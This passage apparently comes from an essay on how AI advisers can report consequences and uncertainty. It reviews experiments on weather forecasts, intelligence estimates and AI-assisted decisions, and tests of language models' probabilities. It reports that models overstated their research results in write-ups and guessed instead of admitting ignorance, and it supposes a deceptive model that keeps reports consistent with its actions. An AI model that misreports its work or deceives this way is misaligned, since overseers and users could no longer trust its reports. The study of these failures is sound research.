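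Better measurement lets evaluators check more outcomes. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers could only infer until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. An independent count of graves would likewise let evaluators check for the hidden deaths. It is harder to think of an instrument that would show whether people are still free to think things through as they want.

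The theorem covers only training that depends on an AI's behavior, so developers might do better by examining its internal workings. Friedl and colleagues hope researchers will try this. But to check a forecast of deaths this way, developers would have to find what corresponds to "deaths" inside the AI's model, which is the translation problem again, for outcomes instead of hypotheses.

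## Experiments with people given advice, outcome forecasts or probabilities

Even an honest and accurate report helps only if people act on it sensibly. An ideal reasoner never does worse with a fuller report, but real people may misjudge a probability or compare it with the wrong threshold, so a simple instruction might serve them better. Psychologists, weather researchers and AI researchers have tested this in experiments.

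These experiments concern things that people understand, such as frost, storm damage and hostages in a building. They compare ways of reporting consequences with each other or with recommendations. None tests what happens when people cannot understand the adviser's hypotheses.

### Salting the roads

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, ran a series of experiments with a computer game about icy roads, which LeClerc (2014) describes in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. In the first experiment, 304 students each managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in game money. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid a $6,000 penalty. Students who finished with a high enough balance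 won a few real dollars. By the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in six, or about 17%.

Each student saw one of four kinds of forecast. The first group saw only the expected low temperature, such as 35°F. The second and third groups also saw the probability of freezing, the second as a percentage, such as 20%, and the third as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this." The fourth group saw the temperature and a computer aid's advice on whether to salt. The aid applied the 17% rule, so its advice was the best available every night.

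To remove the effect of luck, LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost. Salting counted as $1,000, and not salting counted as $6,000 times the probability of freezing. A student who didn't salt at a 40% chance of freezing was therefore charged $2,400, or $1,400 more than for salting, even if it didn't freeze that night.

The forecasts came in two blocks. They missed the actual temperature by about 3°F on average in one block and by about 6.5°F in the other. Some students saw the more accurate block first, and the last two columns of the table cover those students.

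| Forecast | Average shortfall from the best choice, more accurate block first | Average shortfall, less accurate block first | Salted needlessly (10–16% chance of freezing) | Failed to salt when they should have (17–23% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | $316 | 30% | 51% |
| With advice | $293 | $276 | 22% | 51% |
| With probability | $223 | $309 | 10% | 65% |
| With frequency | $205 | $283 | 21% | 54% |

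Among students who saw the more accurate forecasts first, both groups given numbers did significantly better than the group given only temperatures. Advice made no significant difference, even though a student who simply followed it would have had no shortfall. The students given numbers also trusted their forecasts more.

The benefit of numbers disappeared when the less accurate forecasts came first. The advice group then had the smallest shortfall, though the differences between groups could have been due to chance. Students who started with poor forecasts also trusted the later, better ones less. The evidence for giving probabilities therefore comes from about half of the students and may depend on a good first experience with the forecaster.

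Probabilities also had a weakness just above the threshold. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who had advice. The reason may be that students set their cutoffs too high. Those who described using a probability cutoff put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the correct figure. Of the 155 students with probabilities or frequencies, only two mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. The others seem to have thought a 20% chance was too low to act on. Students with only a temperature forecast did as well in this range as those with advice, so little of the difference was due to the advice itself.

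People may therefore dismiss consequence reports about unlikely but serious outcomes. These students tended to dismiss probabilities like the farmers' 9% chance of getting a thriving crop in changed soil.

Probabilities helped most when the forecasts became less accurate. LeClerc compared 22 pairs of nights with the same forecast temperature but a higher chance of freezing in the less accurate block. Students given probabilities correctly salted more often in that block, on 72% of the nights compared with 64% in the accurate block. Students without probabilities salted less often, on 58% compared with 63%. They could see that the forecasts had become unreliable, but they took more risks.

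### Explaining the advice and adding probabilities

The students had some reason to doubt the aid. On the 60 nights with more accurate forecasts, it recommended salting 42 times, and the temperature reached freezing on only 17 of those nights. Good advice produces many false alarms when a penalty is six times the cost of avoiding it, but the students followed the advice for only about three nights on average before departing from it.

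LeClerc's second experiment, with 169 students, tested whether explaining the advice would help. One group read the arithmetic behind the 17% rule. Another read that following the advice would pay off in the long run even though it would often look wrong on a single night. Neither explanation made a significant difference. The average expected cost per night was about $1,075 with either explanation, $1,082 with unexplained advice and $1,094 with a plain forecast. Perfect decisions would have cost $924. Advice did reduce mistakes near the threshold, where students with unexplained advice failed to salt on 43% of the nights when they should have, compared with 52% for those with a plain forecast.

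In the third experiment, 178 students received either a plain forecast or one that combined advice with a number. The average cost was $1,034 with advice and a probability, $1,054 with advice and a frequency, and $1,121 with a plain forecast. LeClerc concluded that the combination kept the strengths of both, improving decisions overall and reducing risk-taking at low probabilities. The overall improvement is well supported, but the reduction in risk-taking is doubtful because, just above the threshold, students given advice and a probability failed to salt 60% of the time, compared with 55% for those given a plain forecast. The experiment had no group given only probabilities, so it can't show how much the advice contributed.

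None of the three experiments told people the expected cost of each option, which would have been the most useful report. With a 20% chance of freezing, it would read, "Salting will cost $1,000. Not salting will cost $1,200 on average." Students in the second experiment could learn the 17% rule but never saw the probability of freezing that night, and those in the third saw the probability but not the rule. Giving them the two expected costs would have spared them the step that most of them got wrong.

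The game should have suited advice well, because everything at stake was in dollars and the aid's rule used the same costs that the players faced. LeClerc suggests that students resisted the advice because it was based on somebody else's tolerance for risk. An orchard owner would be right to resist advice meant for a neighbor with different costs, but the students mostly lost money by resisting. Outside a game, people often can't tell whether the advice they get fits their own costs.

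### False alarms

People ignore good advice in real emergencies too. In 2008, about 40% of the residents ordered to evacuate before Hurricane Ike stayed. Past false alarms may be part of the reason. Roulston and Smith suggested that forecasters could improve compliance by waiting for a higher probability before issuing a warning. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this idea against adding a probability to the warning.

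They had 388 students play the salting game over 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. The penalty was $5,000, which made 20% the correct threshold for salting. The aid recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of the students with an aid also saw the probability. The table gives average expected costs per night, taken from LeClerc's dissertation.

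| Aid recommends salting from | False alarms | Freezes with no warning | Cost if obeyed exactly | Actual cost, advice only | Actual cost, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | $963 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | $920 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | $963 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | $1,138 | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% saved $17 a night, which was not a significant improvement, while keeping it at 20% and adding the probability saved $59. Students who saw the probability were also more likely to follow the advice, perhaps because a false alarm looks less like a mistake when the stated chance of freezing was only 25%.

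The last row shows that giving people a probability as well as a recommendation also helps when the recommendation is based on a badly chosen threshold. The aid recommended acting only when the chance reached 40%, and students would have paid $1,138 a night if they had always followed its advice. Those who had only the advice paid $1,042, because they often ignored it, and those who also had the probability paid $997. If an AI's recommendation reflected the wrong values, a forecast of the outcomes could protect its users in the same way, provided that they understood the outcomes.

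Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, examined whether numbers help only people who are good with them, using three further studies with the salting game. People with better number skills made better decisions when they saw probabilities, but no group did substantially worse for having seen them. In a simpler analysis, people with better number skills did better whatever kind of forecast they had, which suggests that the skill helps with the decision itself as well as with reading the forecast. In their 2013 review, *Decisions With Uncertainty*, Joslyn and LeClerc add that, for numbers to help, their wording must suit the task and the way people think about it.

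### Warnings about what the weather will do

Many people can't tell from a forecast of 100 millimeters of rain whether they will be able to get to work. Several weather services have therefore introduced impact-based warnings, in which forecasters describe the weather and its likely effects, such as blocked roads. According to *Communicating Increased Risk*, the US National Weather Service introduced them to improve its warnings and motivate people to respond appropriately. In interviews, forecasters and emergency managers have widely supported the idea.

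This is similar to the move from hypotheses to consequences, because forecasters replace a description that many people can't interpret with results that they can. But an impact-based warning gives less information than the consequence reports in the earlier examples, since it usually includes no probabilities and does not compare options. *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (Taylor, 2023) describes the UK Met Office's yellow, amber and red warnings, which combine the likelihood of severe weather with its potential impact. The public sees the color but no probability so, as with a single expected utility, people can't tell whether minor disruption is likely or a disaster is possible but unlikely.

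Studies of imaginary storms have had mixed results. In some, people who read about a storm's likely impacts were more likely to plan to protect themselves. Participants in one of these studies played a factory operator deciding whether to send workers to shelter from a tornado, and those in another imagined receiving a thunderstorm warning while hiking in the Swiss mountains. But in *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, Potter, Kreft and colleagues (2018) gave 1,364 New Zealanders a warning about strong winds, and half of the warnings described the likely impacts. People who read about the impacts felt more threatened and better understood what might happen, but they were no more likely to intend to act.

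People may not act in a storm as they say they would in a survey, so Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2020) ran a trial with real wind warnings on a Swiss weather app, reported in *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*. Between December 2018 and February 2019, the app randomly sent users either standard or impact-based warnings, with a link to a short survey. The researchers analyzed 2,615 replies. About 1,400 people considered the warning relevant to them, and the researchers rated their responses on a five-point scale from planning no action to having already canceled activities or taken protective measures. Describing impacts made no difference to these responses. People did more when the wind was stronger and when the warning arrived closer to the event.

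The impact-based warning may have failed to change behavior because it added little information, as a reviewer quoted in the *Point-by-point response to the reviews* pointed out. Both versions of the warning included the severity level and advice such as "avoid forests," and the impact-based version added standard phrases such as "falling of big branches." These phrases were the same for every storm of a given severity, so they could help people understand the severity level but gave no other information about the storm. This explanation is simpler than the one Weyrich and colleagues suggest, which is that fear drives behavior in a real emergency, so extra information adds little. The trial is good evidence that generic descriptions of impacts don't change what people do, but weak evidence about forecasts tailored to a person's own options. For floods, *Exploring protective decision‐making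 in the context of impact‐based flood warnings* likewise notes little scientific evidence that information about impacts improves the public's decisions.

### Saying how far an estimate might move

A report on the value of information has to convey whether it is worth waiting to learn more. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, tested part of such reporting with national security officials. They argue that the "confidence level" intelligence agencies often attach to a probability mixes together how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people disagree about the estimate, and how much the estimate might change with further study.

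Their main example of the last question is the search for Osama bin Laden. In the fall of 2010, intelligence officials told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama asked them to find out more. By the following spring, the officials had little better evidence and had run out of practical ways to identify the occupants. Waiting now offered much less new information than it had in the fall, and every week made it more likely that the occupants would notice the surveillance, so Obama ordered the raid.

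In the experiment, 223 officials at the US National War College each read three imaginary cases. In one, analysts put the chance that rebels were holding five hostages in a certain compound at either 60% or 75%. The case also described the evidence, the level of disagreement among the analysts, and whether they thought further investigation could substantially change their estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser varied each of these at random. The officials rated, on a seven-point scale, whether to approve a raid on the compound, whether to gather more information first, and how hard the raid would be to defend ethically and politically.

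The statement about further investigation had its largest effect on willingness to wait, about twice its effect on any other rating. These are the average ratings for gathering more information first:

| | Estimate could change substantially | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials clearly used the information without any training in what it meant. But when analysts disagreed, officials were almost as inclined to wait when further study was unlikely to help as when it could help. Disagreement is not normally a reason to delay if more investigation won't resolve it. The officials may have thought they could learn something by questioning the analysts, as Obama did when one adviser put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 95% and another at 60%.

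The experiment cannot show whether the officials' decisions were good, because new information is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. If a raid is justified above a 50% chance of finding the hostages, officials have no reason to wait when an estimate of 75% might move by 20 points, but they do when an estimate of 55% might move by 10 points, since it could fall below 50%.

Still, most people can probably grasp the basic idea. In a second experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 people online to forecast political events and rate their confidence in each of the three senses. People gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the pattern of differences showed that they could distinguish being unsure from expecting to learn more. For example, they thought more study was especially unlikely to change their forecasts about whether Congress would pass gun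 control legislation.

Officials may need outside help with the probabilities themselves. Friedman later analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). According to a column in The Japan Times (2025), the study found that the officials tended to be overconfident in what they knew. People who are too sure of an estimate will probably also underrate the value of finding out more.

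### What people learn from a bare AI recommendation

The aid in the salting game followed a simple rule. More recent experiments use advice from AI models that make mistakes. In Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then told them that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, without giving a probability, and they could revise their estimates. ("DGP" stands for the data-generating process, meaning whatever produces the recommendations.)

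Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, people barely changed their answers when the AI agreed with a view they already held fairly firmly. After the AI recommended "over 21," the estimates of people who had started above about 62% did not change on average. People changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a confident estimate, and less when they had been unsure.

Agreement is normally evidence too. Suppose someone is 70% sure that a person is over 21, and an AI that is right 80% of the time for both age groups agrees. If the AI's mistakes are independent of the person's own, the estimate should rise to 0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 90%. People who don't raise their estimate at all are treating the AI's agreement as worthless, although a smaller increase makes sense because both have looked at the same photograph and the same features may have misled them.

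The researchers told about half of the participants how developers had trained the AI, how accurate it was, and how often it recommended "over 21" for people on each side of that age. The same patterns appeared whether or not participants received this information. As with the explained advice in the salting game, general information about how the adviser worked did not make up for the lack of a number in each case. No group saw the AI's probabilities, so the experiment cannot show that seeing them would have helped.

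### Recommendations compared with evidence alone

A recommendation can also change how much evidence people require. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in Britain to judge whether a given theme connected some of the words in each set of 16. One group worked without help. Three groups saw an AI's recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and the AI's uncertainty but saw no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

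Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they answered "yes." Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separately estimates how well people distinguish two cases and the threshold at which they say "yes." A recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 on the theory's scale compared with working unaided, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Seeing the evidence alone did not significantly change the threshold. People who knew more about the task distinguished the cases better, but a recommendation lowered their threshold just as much.

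Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias," but a lower threshold is not always worse. The baseline threshold in their analysis was 1.16, a very cautious one. For someone of moderate ability (1 on the theory's scale), lowering it by 0.34 would raise the share of real themes they spot from about 25% to 37%, and the share of false themes they accept from about 5% to 9%. If half of the themes were real, that person would make fewer mistakes in total. The shift would be harmful in a criminal investigation, where accusing an innocent person is worse than missing a lead. Whether it is harmful in general depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and a bare recommendation does not include that information.

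People who explored the evidence without a recommendation also took longer, spending about 49 seconds on each judgment compared with 29 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. An adviser whose hypotheses people cannot understand could offer little evidence of this kind, because people would not know what it supported.

### Probabilities and explanations from AI models

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared AI answers shown alone with AI answers shown with an explanation or probabilities. In their first study, 27 people tried to find the missing panel in visual patterns. Their accuracy was 37% unaided and 50% after they saw the AI's answer. Then seeing an explanation barely changed their accuracy (49%) but made them more confident.

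The second study gave similar puzzles to 100 people in five groups of 20. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI got six out of ten right. People without help solved 25%, and those who saw the AI's answer solved between 54% and 61%, depending on what came with it. The group shown probabilities scored highest, but its lead over the other AI-assisted groups could easily have been due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people shown probabilities found the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 16% for those shown a written explanation. This difference was suggestive but, with such small groups, not statistically significant. The two groups also saw answers from different AI models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

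People could have used the probabilities better. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 61% to 70% if the AI's answer had replaced the person's whenever the AI's top probability was far enough above its second-highest. They worked out this rule after the experiment, so it may do less well on new puzzles, but the result suggests that people struggled to judge when the AI was reliable.

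The third study used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with 80 people and an AI that was again right 60% of the time. The results were very different:

| What people saw | Correct answers | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 49% | 28% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47% | 35% |
| Answer and explanation by an expert | 56% | 36% |
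| Answer and explanation by the AI | 73% | 48% |

People given only the AI's answer or its probabilities did worse than the AI alone, and only those who read its explanations did better. The probabilities may have been misleading in both studies. Choosing questions so that the AI is wrong 40% of the time can stop its probabilities from matching how often it is right. In the salting game, the probabilities did match how often it froze.

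The visual and verbal puzzles probably gave different results because readers can check a logical argument line by line and find the mistake, but a written account of a visual pattern is harder to check. An AI with illegible hypotheses could not offer an argument that people could check in this way, so its users would lack the kind of help that worked best on the LSAT questions.

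## Tests of language models as advisers under uncertainty

In the salting game, the researchers supplied probabilities they knew were right. Someone who asks a language model for advice can't be sure that its probabilities are right. The model can write "There is a 70% chance that the crop will thrive," but the number may be only weakly related to what the model has inferred from the evidence or what it would choose itself. Researchers have tested models on tasks that resemble each of the three kinds of consequence report.

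### Whether a model's probabilities explain its choices

A report of expected outcomes should reflect all the information the AI has about those outcomes. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients. In a separate conversation, it diagnoses the disease in 20 of them but not the other 80. If the 30% figure reflected all the model's information, the disease would be equally common in both groups. If 12 of the 20 have it (60%) but only 18 of the 80 (about 23%), the model's diagnoses used information that its reports left out.

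Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, built a test on this idea. Write θ for whether the patient is ill, p for the probability the model reports and a for the action it takes. The first condition is

P(θ | p, a) = P(θ | p)

so that anyone who knows the report learns nothing more about the patient from the action. The second condition is about direction. As the reported probability of disease rises, the model should shift toward actions that are relatively better for sick patients. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions if and only if its behavior could have come from a roughly rational agent that believed the reported probabilities. Such an agent favors options with higher expected utility but may choose somewhat at random. The test doesn't require anyone to know what the model values, which is convenient, because nobody does.

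The study tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. Two tasks used real patient records, for heart disease and diabetes. The other two, about feverish and crying children, used probability models built by a pediatrics expert. In each task, every model judged 200 cases five times and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

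All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues compared how well they could predict the disease from the model's reported probability alone and from the probability and the model's action together. In the example of the 100 patients, knowing the action would cut the squared error by about 11%. The average cut was 5–6% for DeepSeek R1 and both versions of GPT-5, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. It was larger for heart disease (16%) than for fever (2%). Recalibrating the reported probabilities did not fix the problem, so they lacked information as well as being miscalibrated.

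The models did better on the second condition. Their choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly in the wrong direction in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the stronger models' probabilities are imperfect but informative summaries of what drives their decisions. These models were all more than a year old by December 2026, and newer ones may do better. But passing the test would not prove that a model is honest, since a sufficiently capable deceptive model could keep its reports consistent with its actions.

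A similar comparison might help the farmers. Suppose an AI gives two microbes the same 78% chance of producing a thriving crop, but recommends only the first because the second changes the soil. Something other than whether the crop thrives or fails must be affecting the advice, and the farmers can ask for an investigation even if they have no word for that factor. They would need to see this in many cases, because models also choose inconsistently for no reason. The comparison would not work with an AI that considered only whether the crop thrives or fails, since it would recommend both microbes.

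### Probabilities that do not add up

The 78% in the microbe example is an average over three hypotheses. Readers of a consequence report have to trust the AI to calculate such averages correctly. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models can do this with ordinary facts about patients.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of heart disease without knowing whether they smoke. It then gives 40% if they smoke, 20% if they don't, and a 30% chance that they smoke. The last three figures imply 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 26%, which contradicts the first answer. In the tests, the language models were typically much less consistent than a conventional statistical model trained on the true frequencies. No language model was consistently the best, and those that did well on the comparison of beliefs and actions did not necessarily do well on this test.

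This may be the most troubling result for consequence reports. A doctor can catch the mistake about smokers by asking for each figure separately. The farmers could ask for the figures behind the 78%, but an AI that gave them all in one answer could adjust them to match it. A stricter check would be to ask for each figure in a fresh conversation, but "Hypothesis 2" would mean nothing there, and the farmers have no other way to refer to it.

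### Judging wording by what readers conclude

Most advice from language models comes as prose, with "probably" and "I'm not sure" in place of numbers. In 2022 Mielke and colleagues used the term "linguistic calibration" for wording whose confidence matches the chance that a claim is right. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended the idea to whole paragraphs by looking at the reader instead of the words. A text is linguistically calibrated for a reader if it leads that reader to make calibrated forecasts:

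P(Y = y | f(x, z) = p) = p(y)

Here z is the text, x is a question the reader faces later, Y is the right answer, and f(x, z) is the reader's forecast, a list p of probabilities for the possible answers. Band and colleagues drew on the work behind decision calibration, which shows why such forecasts are good enough to act on.

Their training method has two steps:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model summarizes them, giving each claim a confidence that matches how often it appears. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the summary reflects that split. The first model then learns to write such summaries directly.
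2. The model writes a paragraph, and a stand-in reader, also a model, uses it to forecast the answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer. A reader who gives it 80% earns the model −0.22, and one who gives it 20% earns −1.61.

The reward is a proper scoring rule applied to the reader's forecast, so the model scores best when its readers end up with the true probabilities. Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on trivia questions. People who read its paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than people who read paragraphs from a version trained only for accuracy, and the first group's answers were about as accurate or better. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions. The model's claims were also better calibrated when it wrote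 biographies, a task it was not trained on.

The same method could in principle train an AI to write consequence reports, using questions such as "How many people will die if the well stays open?" But Band and colleagues assume that the right answer does not depend on the text the model writes. That holds for trivia but not for advice, because advice can affect which option people take, and they see the results of only that option. Band and colleagues also told readers to ignore their prior knowledge, which would be foolish for a doctor or a farmer to do.

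A model's stated uncertainty can also leave out the correct answer. In one of the sample biographies, the trained model wrote that it was uncertain whether Rory Byrne, a designer of Formula One cars, was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so a reader who relied on the paragraph would divide their belief between two wrong answers.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that people take the same probability phrase to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. When events are equally common, they take it to mean a higher probability for the more serious one. "Possibly" could therefore suggest different probabilities for ruined soil and a slightly paler crop. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models rank such phrases in much the same order as people but give them higher probabilities. If a model uses the phrases the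 same way when it writes, it might describe a 30% risk as "unlikely" to people who take the word to mean 20%, which would make the risk sound smaller than it is. A consequence report can avoid this by giving the number.

### Choosing medical tests

An AI that reports the value of information has to identify which evidence is worth gathering. The best results on this come from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, its system for diagnosing simulated patients step by step. The system, or a physician, starts with a few sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate model has the case file and provides only the information requested.

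According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The gap is very large, even considering that the physicians worked alone and that a hospital would normally bring in specialists for cases as hard as those in the journal.

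In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) explain how an earlier version chose its tests. A single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another proposes up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks for errors.

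This arrangement affected cost more than accuracy. OpenAI's o3 model was right in 78.6% of the cases on its own, at an average cost of $7,850. Within the panel, it was right in 79.9%, at an average cost of $2,397, so about 70% of what it spent on its own did not improve accuracy. Cheng (2026) summarizes a similar tendency in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*: across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Higher spending is not always waste, since physicians may order too few tests, but o3's extra spending was plainly wasteful.

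Choosing tests well falls short of reporting what they are worth, because an informative test can be worth nothing, as with the farmers' single trial plot. Suppose a patient has disease A with a probability of 48%, B with 48% and C with 4%. One drug treats both A and B. C needs surgery, which the doctor would risk only if C were at least 20% likely. A test for A removes about four times as much uncertainty as a test for C (1.00 bits compared with 0.24). But even if the test rules out A, the chance of C rises only to about 8%, so the patient gets the drug either way, and only the test for C could change the treatment.

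The benchmark partly allows for this, because Nori and colleagues count a diagnosis as correct if any error in it would leave the treatment largely unchanged. But the score depends on the final diagnosis, and the benchmark doesn't simulate whether patients get better or worse.

MAI-DxO's score also doesn't measure how well it tells people what they would gain from a test. A patient considering a biopsy might want to hear, "There is a 15% chance that the result will change your treatment, and if it does, you can expect to live two years longer." By those figures, the biopsy would add about three and a half months of life on average, before counting its risks. MAI-DxO may be able to produce such figures, but their accuracy would not affect its score.

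Researchers could check such claims with a small change to the benchmark. As suggested for the farmers' tests, the system would state beforehand how likely each result is to change its leading diagnosis. The simulation would also let researchers check its claims about tests it declined to order. When someone orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the model with the case file invents a result consistent with the rest of the case, so such a check would depend partly on that model's medical assumptions and not only on the facts about the patient.

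### Forecasts that people can check

Researchers can score checkable predictions more directly than other kinds of report. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) summarize earlier studies that found language models compare well with many human forecasters of future events. Models are also competitive at predicting the results of experiments in the social sciences and neuroscience.

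A person who already has a forecast needs to know something else, which is whether the AI's forecast would improve it. If they knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth, any new information in those forecasts would help. Usually they know only that the AI is right to some degree. Byun and Wilder ask when such a person can adjust their own forecast toward the AI's and be sure of improving it on average. In their basic model, where errors follow a bell curve, the condition amounts to

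γ < δ × u

Here δ is the lowest covariance that the AI's forecasts might have with the truth, and γ is the highest covariance that its errors might have with the person's errors. (Covariance measures how much two quantities move together.) The last term, u, is the share of the variation in outcomes that the person's forecasts leave unexplained.

Suppose δ is 0.5 and γ is 0.15. Someone whose forecasts leave half of the variation unexplained can safely use the AI, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is more than 0.15. If their forecasts left only a fifth unexplained, the product would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is less than 0.15, so the AI might still help them, but no way of using it would guarantee an improvement. Both forecasters could safely use the AI if the two sets of errors were unrelated or tended to go in opposite directions.

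Byun and Wilder found that models and people tended to make the same mistakes on forecasting and social science questions. Telling a model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it. This is unsurprising, since models learn from what people write. An AI with hypotheses that no person has had might make quite different mistakes, which would make its forecasts more useful to combine with people's but its mistakes harder to anticipate.

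They also show why an average is not always enough. Suppose a research project is worth funding only if its quality score reaches 2. A funder expects a score of 1, with a standard deviation of 1, so the chance of success is about 16%. An AI's forecast then raises the expected score to 1.1 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.7, which lowers the chance of success to about 10%. A funder who was told only the new expected score would wrongly conclude that the project had become more worth funding.

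### Guessing and overstating

An adviser also needs to recognize when it has no answer. The independent firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on factual questions they cannot answer correctly, instead of admitting they do not know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

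These differences are large, but a high rate does not prove that a model is badly calibrated. Suppose a model is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, gives them all, and gets 80 right. Its rate is 100% because it guessed on all 20 questions it got wrong, although most people would have wanted its answers. The rate also doesn't distinguish a confident guess from one that comes with a warning.

Overstated results are harder to excuse. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI discovered this because it could examine the experiments. Someone with only the write-up would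 have overestimated the new method, and probably also the value of paying for more experiments like it.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, has a rule close to consequence reporting. Under the 2025 versions, a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The document also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong.

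When a model should guess depends on how bad a mistake would be, as Rudner argued about accepting hypotheses, so the ranking alone does not determine it. If a right answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, a model should be more than 50% sure before answering when a wrong answer loses 1 point, and more than 80% sure when it loses 4.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) sets a standard that depends less on the decision at hand. Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and should volunteer relevant information by default. Volunteering information is important when an adviser knows of an option nobody has listed. OpenAI's rule keeps answers shorter, but a model can follow it only if it can tell what would matter to the user. The warning about the soil raised the same difficulty.

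### Hypotheses that already have names

People can state every hypothesis in these tests. Heart disease, Byrne's birthplace and the results of social science experiments can all be described in ordinary language. Epoch AI's task comes closest to an exception, because the models had to look for a method they had not seen, but researchers could have read and understood whatever the models found.

Some of the tests would still work for illegible hypotheses. Yamin and colleagues compare a model's reports and choices with what happened, so they need to observe only the outcome, such as a death or a failed crop. The reward that Band and colleagues use also requires only the outcome. The MAI-DxO benchmark compares each diagnosis with a known one, so it would have to score the patient's recovery instead.

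Researchers could get closer to the real problem by inventing a small world with its own science. They would explain the science to a model but not to the people it advises, and would give some "thriving" crops a side effect that those people would hate if they understood it. The model would write consequence reports and the people would choose based on them. The researchers would then teach the people the science and ask whether they regretted their choices. The experiment would measure how often a model warns people about a difference that their categories don't capture. It would still be easier than the real case, because the model would have learned the science from a human explanation.
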